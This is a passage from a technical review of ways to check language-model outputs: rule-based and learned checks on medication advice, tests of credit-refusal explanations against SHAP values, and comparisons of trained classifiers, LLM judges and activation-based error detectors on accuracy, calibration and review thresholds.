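An emergency physician then reviewed 30 of the allowed answers and judged five potentially harmful, two of them at the highest level of severity. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug, none of which the rules covered. The residual error was therefore about 17% based on the physician's review (95% confidence interval 7% to 34%), although the rules had detected none.

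These figures give a rough upper limit on the share of harmful answers the rules could have caught. With repair switched off, the rules stopped 8.7% of this model's answers. If all of those had been harmful, along with 17% of the rest, the rules would have caught about 36% of the harmful answers. This limit ranges from 22% to 57% across the interval around the doctor's result, which depends on one reviewer.

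The physician also reviewed 20 stopped cases but saw only the replacement message, not the original answer. The study therefore can't show how many of the stopped answers were harmless.

### Fixed rules and learned checks

Wu and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 12,376 records to pick out unsafe answers before the repair step. Its AUROC was 0.632, below their target of 0.70, and adding it brought no further improvement. This is weak evidence against learned checks, because the study measured success by counting rule breaches, which the rules already detect exactly. A learned check would be useful if it found errors like the five the doctor noticed, but the study didn't test that.

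The patient-identifier rule flags every mismatch, however rare. But fixed rules can't detect errors that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a plausible wrong value or an invented drug name that no dictionary lists.

Learned checks can extend to cases that nobody listed. In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge whether a prescription was safe for a particular patient, then tested them on drugs absent from the training data. The table shows a few of the results.

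| Learned check | Unsafe prescriptions caught | Safe prescriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 83.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on worked explanations | 96.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, also trained to check each type of risk in turn | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| WildGuard-7B, trained on worked explanations | 87.1% | 3.7% |
| ShieldGemma-2B, also rewarded for naming the right risks | 98.4% | 40.1% |

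Just over half the benchmark's prescriptions are unsafe. If only 1% were, then in every 1,000 prescriptions, the version of Qwen3-14B with the 7.2% false-alarm rate would catch nearly all 10 unsafe ones but also flag about 71 safe ones, so only about 12% of its flags would be correct. The test may also make learned checks look better than they are, because another language model, Claude, wrote both the training and the test scenarios from drug reference pages.

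Khosravi and colleagues argue that medication safety needs a patient-specific check instead of a fixed rule. Ibuprofen, for example, is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who has kidney impairment or takes warfarin. A fixed rule could easily cover both dangers, but it is hard to write and update rules for every combination of drug, dose and condition. Learned checks, however, may pick up the wrong clue. Khosravi and colleagues found that ordinary training led models to rely more on the wording of a case and on whether a patient profile was present than on what the profile contained.

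Fixed rules and learned checks can both go out of date. MEDIC's catalogue takes in new drugs daily, and a pharmacist can add a missing entry without changing anything else. Updating a learned check, for example after a hospital changes its language model, usually means retraining it on newly labelled cases.

Fixed rules can cause errors too, particularly if they rewrite an output instead of stopping it. Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, tested a small language model that extracts medicines from photographs of prescriptions. Rules that removed unsupported names cut the number of false medicines from 45 to one and deleted no correct ones, although the model had found only about six of the 76 correct medicines. Another rule replaced the model's frequency and duration with numbers found within 50 characters of the drug's name. On a prescription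 with several lines, those numbers could belong to a different drug. This rule introduced seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named medicines.

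## Credit decisions: testing the explanation against the scoring model

Lenders usually score the applicant with a statistical model and use the language model only to explain the score, in a letter or a note for a loan officer. The language model can't change the decision, but it can give the wrong reasons for it. A refused applicant may then dispute or fix the wrong thing.

Errors of this kind are unusually easy to test for, because SHAP values list the factors behind each score, with the size and direction of each factor's effect. A program can compare the explanation with that list.

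### Scoring one explanation

Suppose the average applicant has a 15% predicted risk of default and one applicant has a 42% risk. The lender refuses the loan, and a language model writes: "The main reasons were your income and your recent applications for credit. Your short time in your job and your age also raised the risk."

| Factor | SHAP value | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +17 points | Not mentioned | Main factor omitted |
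| Recent credit applications | +9 points | Raised the risk | Right |
| Time in job | +5 points | Raised the risk | Right |
| Income | −4 points | Raised the risk | Wrong direction |
| Age | Not in the model | Raised the risk | Wrong factor |

The explanation includes three of the four factors on the SHAP list, an overlap of 75%. But the letter doesn't tell the applicant that the loan amount was the main problem, and it lists income as a problem when income helped the application.

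Kendall's τ, which the kidney study used to compare rankings, can measure how well the explanation's ranking matches the SHAP values. The explanation ranks income first, then applications, then time in job, while the SHAP values put income last. The two rankings agree on one pair (applications above time in job) and disagree on the other two, so τ is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that automates this comparison. One component extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the text and reports any that differ from the SHAP table. Another looks up the correct entry and sends the language model instructions for fixing the error.

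### Language models as credit scorers

A lender could instead ask a language model for both the score and the reasons. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared three small open language models with LightGBM on about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. LightGBM trained on 80% of the loans. The language models received the same 21 features, such as income and loan grade, but no examples of loans with known outcomes.

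LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.61 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Combining LightGBM with Gemma lowered the AUROC to 0.70. These three language models are small and old, but Claude Sonnet 5 also ranked clients worse than a random forest did in the credit card study by Datta and Prahallad.

The researchers then calculated SHAP values for all four models. This takes a lot of computation for a language model, because the program has to rerun the model with different features hidden. Each loan took about 440 runs, so they used a sample of 250 loans and only four random orders of the features. The resulting values are rough estimates.

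Of the ten features in the paper's comparison, loan grade had the largest average effect in all three language models and the smallest in LightGBM. But LightGBM relied most on sub-grade, which contains the grade (sub-grade B3 is part of grade B), so the language models and LightGBM may have used much the same information under different names.

The models also differed on the direction of the interest rate's effect. A higher rate counted toward repayment in LightGBM but against it in all three language models. Sub-grade already reflects much of the risk, so the interest rate may have a different effect once LightGBM has taken sub-grade into account. An accurate explanation of LightGBM's score would have to include this effect, even though the opposite sounds more sensible.

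AlMarri and colleagues also asked each language model whether a feature would help, hurt or make no difference. All three answered that a high debt-to-income ratio hurts an application. But Gemma's SHAP values suggested that high ratios raised its estimate of repayment. AlMarri and colleagues describe such mismatches but don't report how often they occur. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) reports the same problem on loan and bankruptcy data, with many wrong directions even among the three most important features.

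### Guessing the scoring model's reasons

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can work out why a separate model gave its score. They trained logistic regression and XGBoost on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features. For 500 test loans, each language model received the borrower's details and the predicted risk, and had to name the four most important factors. Some prompts also included two solved examples, the training loans with the highest and lowest predicted risk.

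The table gives the average share of the four named factors that were also in the scoring model's top four. Choosing four features at random would give 16.7%.

| Language model | Solved examples | Overlap with logistic regression | Overlap with XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | None | 19.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 6.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 6.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Two | 51.5% | 38.3% |
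| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two | 41.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Two | 18.2% | 20.4% |

None of the 2,994 usable lists produced without examples had all four factors right, compared with 21 of the 3,000 produced with examples. Three of the six averages without examples were worse than random choice.

Some of the wrong lists may have been nearly right, because some of the 24 features overlap. They include both the highest and the lowest value of the borrower's FICO credit score, which differ by only four points in the paper's examples, and both grade and sub-grade. A list that names one in place of the other loses a point over a small difference. Even so, when a language model doesn't have the scoring model's factors, its list is mostly a guess based on general ideas about credit.

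When the prompt supplied the full ranking, the models made only one error in 3,000 outputs. Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months", and an automatic check of feature names against the permitted list caught it. But the prompt told the models to copy the list exactly, so this was a test of copying. The outputs contained no sentences or directions of effect, so most of the mistakes in the invented letter could not have occurred.

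### Explanations written from the right factors

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) examines what happens when the language model has to write prose. The scoring model combined four boosted-tree models with a neural network and had an AUROC of 0.954 on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. For each applicant, phi-2, a very small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, received the four strongest factors and their directions, the applicant's details, and some general information about the scoring model.

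The paper reports one explanation in detail. The applicant earned $92,000 a year, wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and had a predicted default risk of 94%. Phi-2's explanation attributed the risk to age, income, home ownership and the venture. According to the reference values, age, income and the venture lowered the risk, so the explanation gave the wrong direction for three of its four factors. It also omitted the loan amount, which had by far the largest effect, and included age, which was not among the four factors listed in the prompt.

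In places, the paper describes the three errors as reversals of factors that phi-2 was given, which can't be true of age. The paper also gives no failure rate, because Pratama and Tseng checked only this case.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) report the missing rates for better models in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They trained a random forest on the German Credit data, which contains loan applications from the 1970s, and selected 100 applicants it would refuse. Five language models then explained each refusal using the three largest SHAP values.

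| Language model | Top-three factors mentioned | Directions right | Ranks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 98.3% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.0% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.7% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

The language models rarely omitted a factor, but the smaller ones often reversed its direction, even though the prompt contained the signed values. In 86% of the direction errors across this and three other datasets on jobs and education, the model gave something that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these "plausible falsehoods". In the German data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described this correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 usually got such surprising factors right.

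Claude's 2% error rate is per factor, so with three factors in each letter, up to about 6% of refusal letters could contain a reversed reason. The German data may be harder than a modern lender's, though, because several of its factors work in unexpected ways.

Such errors can also affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini tended to rank checking-account status first regardless of its SHAP value. That feature was the main factor for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so GPT-4o mini identified the main factor correctly for 90% of men and 65% of women. Hiding the applicant's sex wouldn't fix this error, because the error comes from the other features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences of this kind between groups.

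### Whether an automatic check finds the errors

Pratama and Tseng's system did not check the finished text. They propose three tests: the text must name only the supplied factors, match their directions, and mention the largest one. Phi-2's explanation fails all three, so any one of them would have blocked it. If an explanation fails any test, the lender can send a letter based on a fixed template instead.

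They describe these tests as needing almost no computation and no other model. That is true of comparing the explanation's claims with the scoring model, but a program first has to work out what the text claims. "Your income was not enough to offset the size of the loan" mentions income without clearly stating whether it raised or lowered the score, and a keyword search could easily misinterpret it.

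Van den Bulck and colleagues used another language model, Grok 4.20, to extract the claims, and ordinary code to compare them with the SHAP table. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 completely correct. Of the roughly 300 directions in those extractions, one was wrong. They used the method only to measure errors, but these figures suggest it would also work well for blocking letters that contain them.

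The alternative is to ask a second language model to judge the whole explanation. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on explanations of models that predicted incomes, diamond prices, wine quality, film-review sentiment and the contents of images. The researchers labelled the explanations by hand.

| Writer | Checker | Bad explanations caught | Good explanations flagged |
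|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | Qwen3 30B | 182 of 209 (87%) | 18 of 731 (2%) |
| gpt-oss 20B | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 9 of 209 (4%) | 23 of 731 (3%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | gpt-oss 20B | 181 of 234 (77%) | 19 of 486 (4%) |
| Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss 20B | 170 of 188 (90%) | 30 of 271 (11%) |

The paper's text gives 164 blocked explanations for the first pair, apparently because it subtracts the 18 false alarms from the 182 correct flags. With 182 correct flags, precision was 91% and the residual error was 3.6%, down from 22% without a check.

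The choice of checker matters, since DeepSeek-R1 accepted almost everything. Mermigkis and colleagues also sent 65 faulty explanations back to the writers with the checker's comments. Every pair of models eventually produced accepted versions of at least 63 of the 65. But the checker decided what to accept, so some of the accepted versions may still have been wrong.

For a lender with a SHAP table, extracting the letter's claims and comparing them with the table by rule is probably better than judging the whole text. The language model then only has to identify the claims, and an auditor can see which entry failed. Judging the whole text makes more sense for errors that no table covers, such as an invented cause.

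### When the SHAP values are in doubt

SHAP values are themselves only an approximate account of the scoring model, and other methods give different accounts. LIME, the main alternative, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs the scoring model on each and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the explanation.

Pratama and Tseng compared LIME and SHAP on their own scoring model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. For the eight shared features, Kendall's τ was 0.43, meaning the methods agreed on the order of 20 of the 28 pairs. LIME's most important feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

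The paper's reference values average the two methods, so this disagreement also affects the phi-2 case. The paper describes the averaging as discarding signs, but the prompt contained signed values, so it is unclear where the signs came from.

Another of their warnings is less convincing. Income raised the risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest, which they treat as a sign of instability. But SHAP values compare each applicant with an average. Even in a simple model where more income always lowers the risk, income would count against people who earn less than average and in favor of people who earn more.

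Whether a feature raises or lowers an applicant's risk can depend on which average the applicant is compared with. The invented applicant's income lowered the risk compared with all applicants, but it could raise the risk compared with accepted applicants, who may earn more. Van den Bulck and colleagues' prompts included SHAP values from the scoring model but average feature values for accepted applicants only. This mismatch may have caused some of the wrong directions.

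Correlated features create a different problem. In Pratama and Tseng's model, a previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 features because the loan grade already reflected it. A letter based on the SHAP values would give the grade as a reason and leave out the default. It would describe the model accurately, but the applicant would not learn what had lowered the grade.

The meaning of a mismatch therefore depends on what the language model received. If the prompt contained the SHAP table and the letter contradicts it, the letter misreports its source, whether or not the table describes the scoring model accurately. If the language model had to produce reasons without the table, as in most of Geng and colleagues' tests, a mismatch shows only that those reasons differ from one method's answer. Neither result shows that the refusal was wrong. The kidney study used disagreement about reasons to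 predict wrong answers, but none of these credit studies tested that use.

### Why lenders keep the two models apart

The law is one reason to test these explanations. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act govern the notices lenders send to refused applicants, including the specific reasons they must give. Geng and colleagues asked for four factors because such notices usually focus on a few main reasons, but they caution that a SHAP ranking doesn't by itself satisfy the law. The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk and, as Van den Bulck and colleagues explain, gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role in a decision.

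When a separate scoring model makes the credit decision, the lender can derive the reasons from that model and recompute them if the applicant complains. If a language model made the decision, the lender would have to trust the explanation it generated or run it hundreds of times per applicant to estimate SHAP values.

Bank supervision is the other reason. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the best-known US guidance on checking models, which was issued in 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

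The new Federal Reserve guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which experts who are independent enough to be objective examine a model and have the standing to get it changed. When a model's theory is hard to assess directly, the guidance also suggests comparing the model with others or measuring how interpretable it is.

Pratama and Tseng's results show why such comparisons are useful. Their five-part scoring model caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults than a random forest did, and rejected four fewer good applicants. A bank could reasonably decide that this gain doesn't justify using a model that is much harder to explain.

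The April guidance excludes generative AI and fixed rules, so it covers neither a language model that writes refusal letters nor a rule that checks those letters against the SHAP table. Supervisors can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law.

The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for examiners who review banks' use of generative AI and AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework creates no new requirements, but its topics include testing whether controls work and keeping records that let a bank reconstruct significant AI actions. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* adds that examiners should adjust their reviews to the importance of each use. For a refusal letter, a suitable record would include the score, the SHAP table, the language model's text and the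 result of the check.

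## Small trained classifiers compared with language models as the checker

A lender can have a second language model judge each of its refusal letters, as Mermigkis and colleagues did with other explanations, or it can train a small classifier on letters that people have marked as right or wrong. The language model, which engineers call a judge in this role, needs no labelled examples. The classifier needs them, but it runs faster and gives the same letter the same score every time.

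*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) compares small trained classifiers with language models at decision gates, the points in a program where software decides something without a person, such as whether to pay, hold or reject an invoice. The study shows how well each kind of model answers a narrow question with fixed options. It tests routing and workflow decisions rather than checks on another model's output, so it doesn't measure how often either kind catches another model's errors.

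### Accuracy with and without training labels

The trained classifiers included DeBERTa-v3-large, a network with under half a billion parameters that sorts text into categories, and a logistic regression on text embeddings. Both learned from each task's labelled examples. The language models (Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-27B and two smaller ones) received only the question and the options. Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted option without writing text, also received only these.

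Four of the tasks used 2,000 workflow decisions (on invoices, customer service, security incidents and AI agent logs), 600 virtual assistant requests with 150 possible purposes, 616 bank queries with 77 possible purposes, and 492 Reddit comments with six possible emotions.

| Model | Task labels | Workflow | Assistant | Bank | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Yes | 79.3% | 95.3% | 95.0% | 75.6% |
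| Logistic regression | Yes | 70.2% | 94.8% | 93.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | No | 74.1% | 94.2% | 82.1% | 57.3% |
| Jev | No | 73.2% | 91.3% | 82.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | No | 72.1% | 92.8% | 82.5% | 60.6% |
| A DeBERTa model without task labels | No | 41.1% | 50.7% | 68.3% | 49.0% |

DeBERTa was the most accurate on all four tasks, though its lead over Gemma on the assistant requests was not significant. Logistic regression came close to DeBERTa on both sets of requests but did worse than Gemma on the workflow decisions. A similar network without the labels did far worse than the language models (bottom row), which shows how much the labels contribute. The largest language model tested had 31 billion parameters, so a leading commercial model might have narrowed the gap.

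### What the labels teach

Higher agreement with the labels matters only if the labels are good. The workflow labels came from a small language model that answered every question three times. A new answer from that model matched a reference built from its other answers only 73.5% of the time, less often than DeBERTa matched the labels. DeBERTa had apparently learned the small model's average behaviour very well, but that doesn't make its decisions on invoices better than Gemma's.

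An open decision model called decider-2b scored 80.3% on social media posts labelled by their hashtags, compared with Jev's 50.4%. Decider-2b had been trained on posts from the same collection. It kept its lead when Rafe and Das removed the test posts that were also in its training data, so it hadn't simply memorised them. But on the Reddit comments, which several people had labelled, the two models were almost level, at 61.8% and 60.4%. Decider-2b had learned how posts in the first collection were labelled rather than a general ability to recognise emotions.

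Labels also can't supply information that the text lacks. When predicting whether an online discussion would turn into a personal attack, DeBERTa was right 59.2% of the time and Jev 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%. A hospital could see the same result if it trained a classifier to find wrong diagnoses from notes that don't contain the deciding fact.

### Reply formats and option names

A language model used as a checker can also fail because of how it formats its replies, even when its judgement is sound. Rafe and Das asked the models to choose an option by its code and to give their probabilities in a fixed format. Mistral-Small-24B often copied the option's description along with its code, and the program that read the replies couldn't use 77% of them on the hashtag task. The model's accuracy was 24.3% with this program and 46.4% with one that accepted the added descriptions. A program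 can avoid the problem by using the probabilities that the language model assigns to each option's code instead of its written reply.

The names of the options also affect a language model's answers. In one experiment, researchers swapped the labels "yes" and "no" but left the descriptions in place, so that "yes" was paired with the description of a no. On the yes-or-no workflow questions, the swap changed 50.5% of Jev's answers and lowered its AUROC from 0.89 to 0.31. It changed 17.2% of Gemma's answers and between 40% and 49% of those from Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral. With meaningless labels such as digits, Jev's answers barely changed. Few people would swap labels this way, but a question such as "Is this letter free of errors?" poses a similar problem, since "yes" means that nothing is wrong. A logistic regression doesn't have this weakness, because its categories are only numbered outputs.

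### Whether the probabilities are right

The trained classifiers were not clearly better calibrated than the language models. On the assistant requests, the expected calibration error was small throughout, at 0.017 for logistic regression, 0.036 for DeBERTa, 0.032 for Jev and 0.022 for the probabilities stated in Gemma's replies. On the workflow decisions, Jev's error was 0.033, but Gemma's was 0.106 for its stated probabilities and 0.244 for its token probabilities. Gemma's token probability for its chosen option was at least 99.9% in 78% of those decisions, although Gemma was right in only 74% of them.

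Temperature scaling, a common fix for poor calibration, raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. The ranking of the options doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Fitting T on separate workflow examples cut the calibration error of Gemma's token probabilities from 0.244 to 0.064.

But T has to fit the task. Kev-9B, another open decision model, comes with a T of 2.30 that its developer chose using questions with few options. On the assistant requests, which have 150 options, this setting raised the calibration error from 0.051 to 0.377.

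### Setting a threshold

A decision gate accepts a model's most probable answer if its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a person or a stronger model. A checker can apply the same rule to its estimate of the probability that the language model's output is right.

Suppose a well-calibrated checker gives 600 of 1,000 outputs a 99% chance of being right, 300 a 90% chance and 100 a 60% chance. The three groups contain 6, 30 and 40 errors.

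| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Sent to review | Wrong among reviewed | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 6 (1%) | 400 | 70 | 59.4% |
| 80% | 900 | 36 (4%) | 100 | 40 | 86.4% |
| None | 1,000 | 76 (7.6%) | 0 | – | 92.4% |

A team that will tolerate 5% errors among the accepted outputs can use a threshold of 80% here rather than 95%, because the threshold applies to the least certain output accepted, while the error rate is an average over all of them. Raising the threshold to 95% sends another 300 outputs to review and finds 30 more errors, which is worth doing if an error costs more than ten times as much as a review.

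The last column gives the yield, the share of all cases that the system accepts and gets right without human help. As the threshold rises, the accepted outputs become more accurate, but the yield falls.

### How much yield a low error rate costs

The same trade-off appears in Jev's results, and its size depends on the task. Rafe and Das chose thresholds on separate data to keep the error rate among accepted answers at 5%. They also tried a stricter method, Learn-then-Test, which guarantees with at least 90% confidence that the error rate will stay at or below 5% if new cases resemble the calibration data. It tests 50 thresholds fixed in advance and keeps the lowest threshold for which the calibration data rule out an error rate above 5%, after correcting for the number of tests. The yields in this table follow from the published rates.

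| Rule for Jev | Task | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | Assistant | 100% | 8.7% | 91% |
| Aim for 5% errors | Assistant | 93% | 4.9% | 88% |
| Guarantee at most 5% | Assistant | 53% | 0.9% | 52% |
| Accept everything | Workflow | 100% | 26.8% | 73% |
| Aim for 5% errors | Workflow | 17% | 5.8% | 16% |
| Guarantee at most 5% | Workflow | 8% | 2.4% | 8% |

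On the assistant requests, nearly halving the error rate lowered yield by only three points. On the workflow decisions, the same target left people to decide 83% of the cases, and the error rate among the rest was still slightly above 5%. The guarantee reduces yield on both tasks because it has to allow for the possibility that the calibration data are unrepresentative by chance.

Checkers with similar overall accuracy can differ widely in yield. On the workflow decisions, Qwen3.6-27B without reasoning was 73.3% accurate when the researchers used its token probabilities, and Jev was 73.2% accurate. But at the 5% error target, Qwen could accept 41% of the decisions and Jev only 17%, because Qwen's probabilities separated easy cases from hard ones much better. A team choosing a checker should therefore compare candidates at the error rate it intends to allow.

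### Withholding an answer and repairing it

A filter only decides which of the language model's answers to use, so it can't raise the yield above the model's own accuracy. If the model gets 92.4% of the cases right, as in the invented example, no threshold can give right answers in more than 92.4% of all cases. A higher yield requires something that replaces wrong answers with right ones.

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, an article from November 2026, describes a benchmark of six checks stacked on a language model. Voting among several answers and asking the model to correct itself withheld doubtful records but did not recover accuracy. Fixed checks did better than paid models. The first extraction step limited the yield of the whole system, so the article recommends improving that step before adding checks. It also recommends replacing generated text with a fixed lookup where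 possible. For example, a hospital can look up a drug's standard code in a table.

A second model can repair answers if it does well on the cases the first model doubts. Rafe and Das express this as a formula:

final accuracy = first model's accuracy + share passed on × (second model's accuracy − first model's accuracy, both on the cases passed on)

In the best example, this-that-model-1.0, a small open decision model, was right on 86.3% of the assistant requests. When it passed the quarter of requests it was least certain about to Jev, accuracy rose to 92.7%. That is about 38 more right answers among the roughly 150 requests passed on, so Jev must have been about 25 percentage points more accurate than the small model on those. The pair was also slightly more accurate than Jev alone (91.3%) at 43% of the cost, but the difference in accuracy was not significant.

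Much of the small model's success came from training on the benchmark's training examples. Kev-9B, which was not trained on them, passed 56% of the requests on to Jev, and the pair cost more than Jev alone without being more accurate. The formula also suggests why self-correction gives disappointing results. The second model is the same as the first, so the difference in accuracy is probably close to zero unless the second attempt has new information.

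### Requests that fit none of the options

Real systems also receive cases that nobody planned for. The assistant test included 200 requests that matched none of the 150 purposes, and a good gate should send all of them to a person. Rafe and Das measured how well each model's highest probability separated these requests from the ordinary ones. DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.989 and logistic regression 0.955, compared with 0.925 for Gemma and 0.921 for Jev.

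Even an AUROC of 0.92 can leave many bad cases above the threshold. With a threshold that kept errors on ordinary requests near 5%, Jev accepted 92% of the ordinary requests (about 552, 26 of them wrong) and 31% of the unfamiliar ones (about 62, all of them wrong). In total, 88 of the 614 accepted requests were wrong, or 14%, almost three times the intended rate.

Kev-9B accepted far fewer requests, 61% of the ordinary ones and 1.5% of the unfamiliar ones, and about 6% of everything it accepted was wrong. Adding an option named "out of scope" cut the share of unfamiliar requests accepted from 31% to 19.5% for Jev and from 33% to 17% for Gemma, while both still accepted more than 90% of ordinary requests.

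A quarter of the requests in this test were unfamiliar, which is probably more than most services receive, so a hospital would need to estimate its own share. DeBERTa's better ranking is promising but doesn't give an error rate, and the study doesn't report how many unfamiliar requests the model would accept at a fixed threshold.

### Speed, price and harder judgements

The trained classifiers were fast. DeBERTa took 58 milliseconds for an assistant request on a modest graphics card, and logistic regression took 7 milliseconds on a different machine. Gemma took 28 seconds to write out its probabilities for five workflow questions in an unoptimised setup. It took under 0.7 seconds when the program used its token probabilities instead.

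The checker's computing cost matters less than the cost of human review. A thousand workflow decisions cost $0.008 with Jev, $0.06 with Gemma's written replies and $0.62 with Qwen3.6-27B's reasoning. A reviewer who earns $30 an hour and spends one minute on each case costs $0.50 per case. In medicine or lending, a checker that sends slightly fewer cases to review can therefore justify a much higher computing bill. The larger expense for a trained classifier is probably the labels, whose cost the study doesn't include.

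*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails, which filter a language model's inputs and outputs, on safety performance, cost and speed. Red Hat sells AI software to companies, so it has a commercial interest in how its guardrails perform.

Some checks require more than choosing from a list. Rafe and Das cite Li and colleagues, who used Jev to judge other models' answers. Jev was right 95.8% of the time when it was confident and 47.7% when it wasn't, which makes it a useful first filter. It fell further behind a stronger judge when it had to check an argument of several steps. Rafe and Das also cite Huang and colleagues, who tested Jev on radiology reports. Its error counts were closer to the experts' than an open language model's were, but a program that matched individual findings agreed better with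 the experts on clinically significant errors.

A small model can check free text without labelled errors if it has the source document. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that drafts damage reports on medical devices. Fixed rules compare dates, serial numbers and other exact values with the source, and embeddings measure how similar each remaining statement is to the source. The system detected over 83% of invented exact values and 72% of invented statements. Similarity is a rough test, though, because "the pump failed" and "the pump had not failed" may have similar embeddings.

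### Classifiers that use the language model's activations

The checkers described so far work from text. Others use the activations of the language model that produced the answer. Activations are the numbers each layer of the model computes for every token. One of these checkers, ReXTrust, was the most accurate check on generated X-ray findings in Hardy and colleagues' comparison.

The simplest version is a logistic regression whose features are the activations, often several thousand of them. Suppose there are only two activations, 0.8 and −0.3, with weights of 2 and −4 and a constant of −1. The sum is 1.6 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.8, which the S-shaped curve converts to an 86% chance of an error. The weights describe a pattern of activity that was more common when the model made mistakes. The classifier learns from labels which patterns indicate errors, whereas a word-level entropy check relies on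 the assumption that uncertainty means error.

Chao, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Deep Dive*, use small neural networks instead of logistic regressions. Their system, REDD, fills tables with facts from documents so that people can analyse them. It checks each value in four steps:

1. Qwen3-30B, an open language model, writes a value such as "Central Hospital".
2. For each layer, the program takes the average and the maximum of the activations over the value's tokens.
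3. A separate small network for each layer converts these numbers into a probability that the value is wrong.
4. A calibration step combines the layers' probabilities, along with how much they disagree, and decides whether to send the value to a person.

The networks learned from 50 labelled entries for each query, and the calibration step used another 150. People can make the labels by comparing each value with the document. Alternatively, several stronger language models extract the same value, and the program labels Qwen's version wrong if it differs from the majority. The final accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the two methods. However, language models make some of the same mistakes, and the program would label an error correct if Qwen shared it with the majority.

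### How many errors REDD found

Chao and colleagues tested REDD on five collections. GPT-5 wrote the text in two of them from database tables, one covers companies and football, and the other two contain US medical device filings and legal contracts. People corrected the values REDD flagged, so the published accuracy is for REDD and its reviewers together. If the reviewers fixed every flagged error, the catch rates would be roughly as follows.

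| Collection | Right before the check | Right after correction | Implied catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (generated text) | 93.8% | 99.3% | 89% | 3.8% |
| Bird (generated text) | 94.9% | 99.4% | 88% | 3.9% |
| Galois (companies and football) | 87.3% | 98.9% | 91% | 2.7% |
| FDA (medical-device filings) | 96.5% | 99.0% | 71% | 3.2% |
| CUAD (legal contracts) | 66.1% | 98.3% | unclear | 7.2% |

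These are good results for a check that needs so few labels. In 1,000 Spider values, it would catch about 55 of the 62 errors and flag 36 correct values, so 60% of its flags would be right. The abstract's claim of error rates below 1% holds for only two of the five collections, although the FDA result is at 1%.

Some of the contracts are far too long for Qwen to process at once, so the final version of REDD splits each contract and merges the extracted values. A version without merging reached only 72.4%, so the check doesn't account for all of the improvement on the contracts.

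The FDA catch rate is below the 85% calibration target. Chao and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee for that target, but their proof counts only the wrong values in the calibration data, while the published procedure counts right and wrong values together. This matters when errors are rare, because if 6% of the values are wrong, a rule can cover 85% of all the examples and still miss every error. The calibration data also probably contain few errors. A random sample of 150 values would include about nine at Spider's error rate and five at the FDA collection's.

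REDD has a setting that raises accuracy by increasing how much of the data is reviewed. On Spider, reviewing 9.2% of the data gave 97.5% accuracy, and reviewing 31% gave 99.8%. The paper reports 608 false alarms at the second setting. That can't be a count of rows, because 31% of an average table of 1,733 rows is 537, which is fewer than the false alarms reported.

### What such a checker depends on

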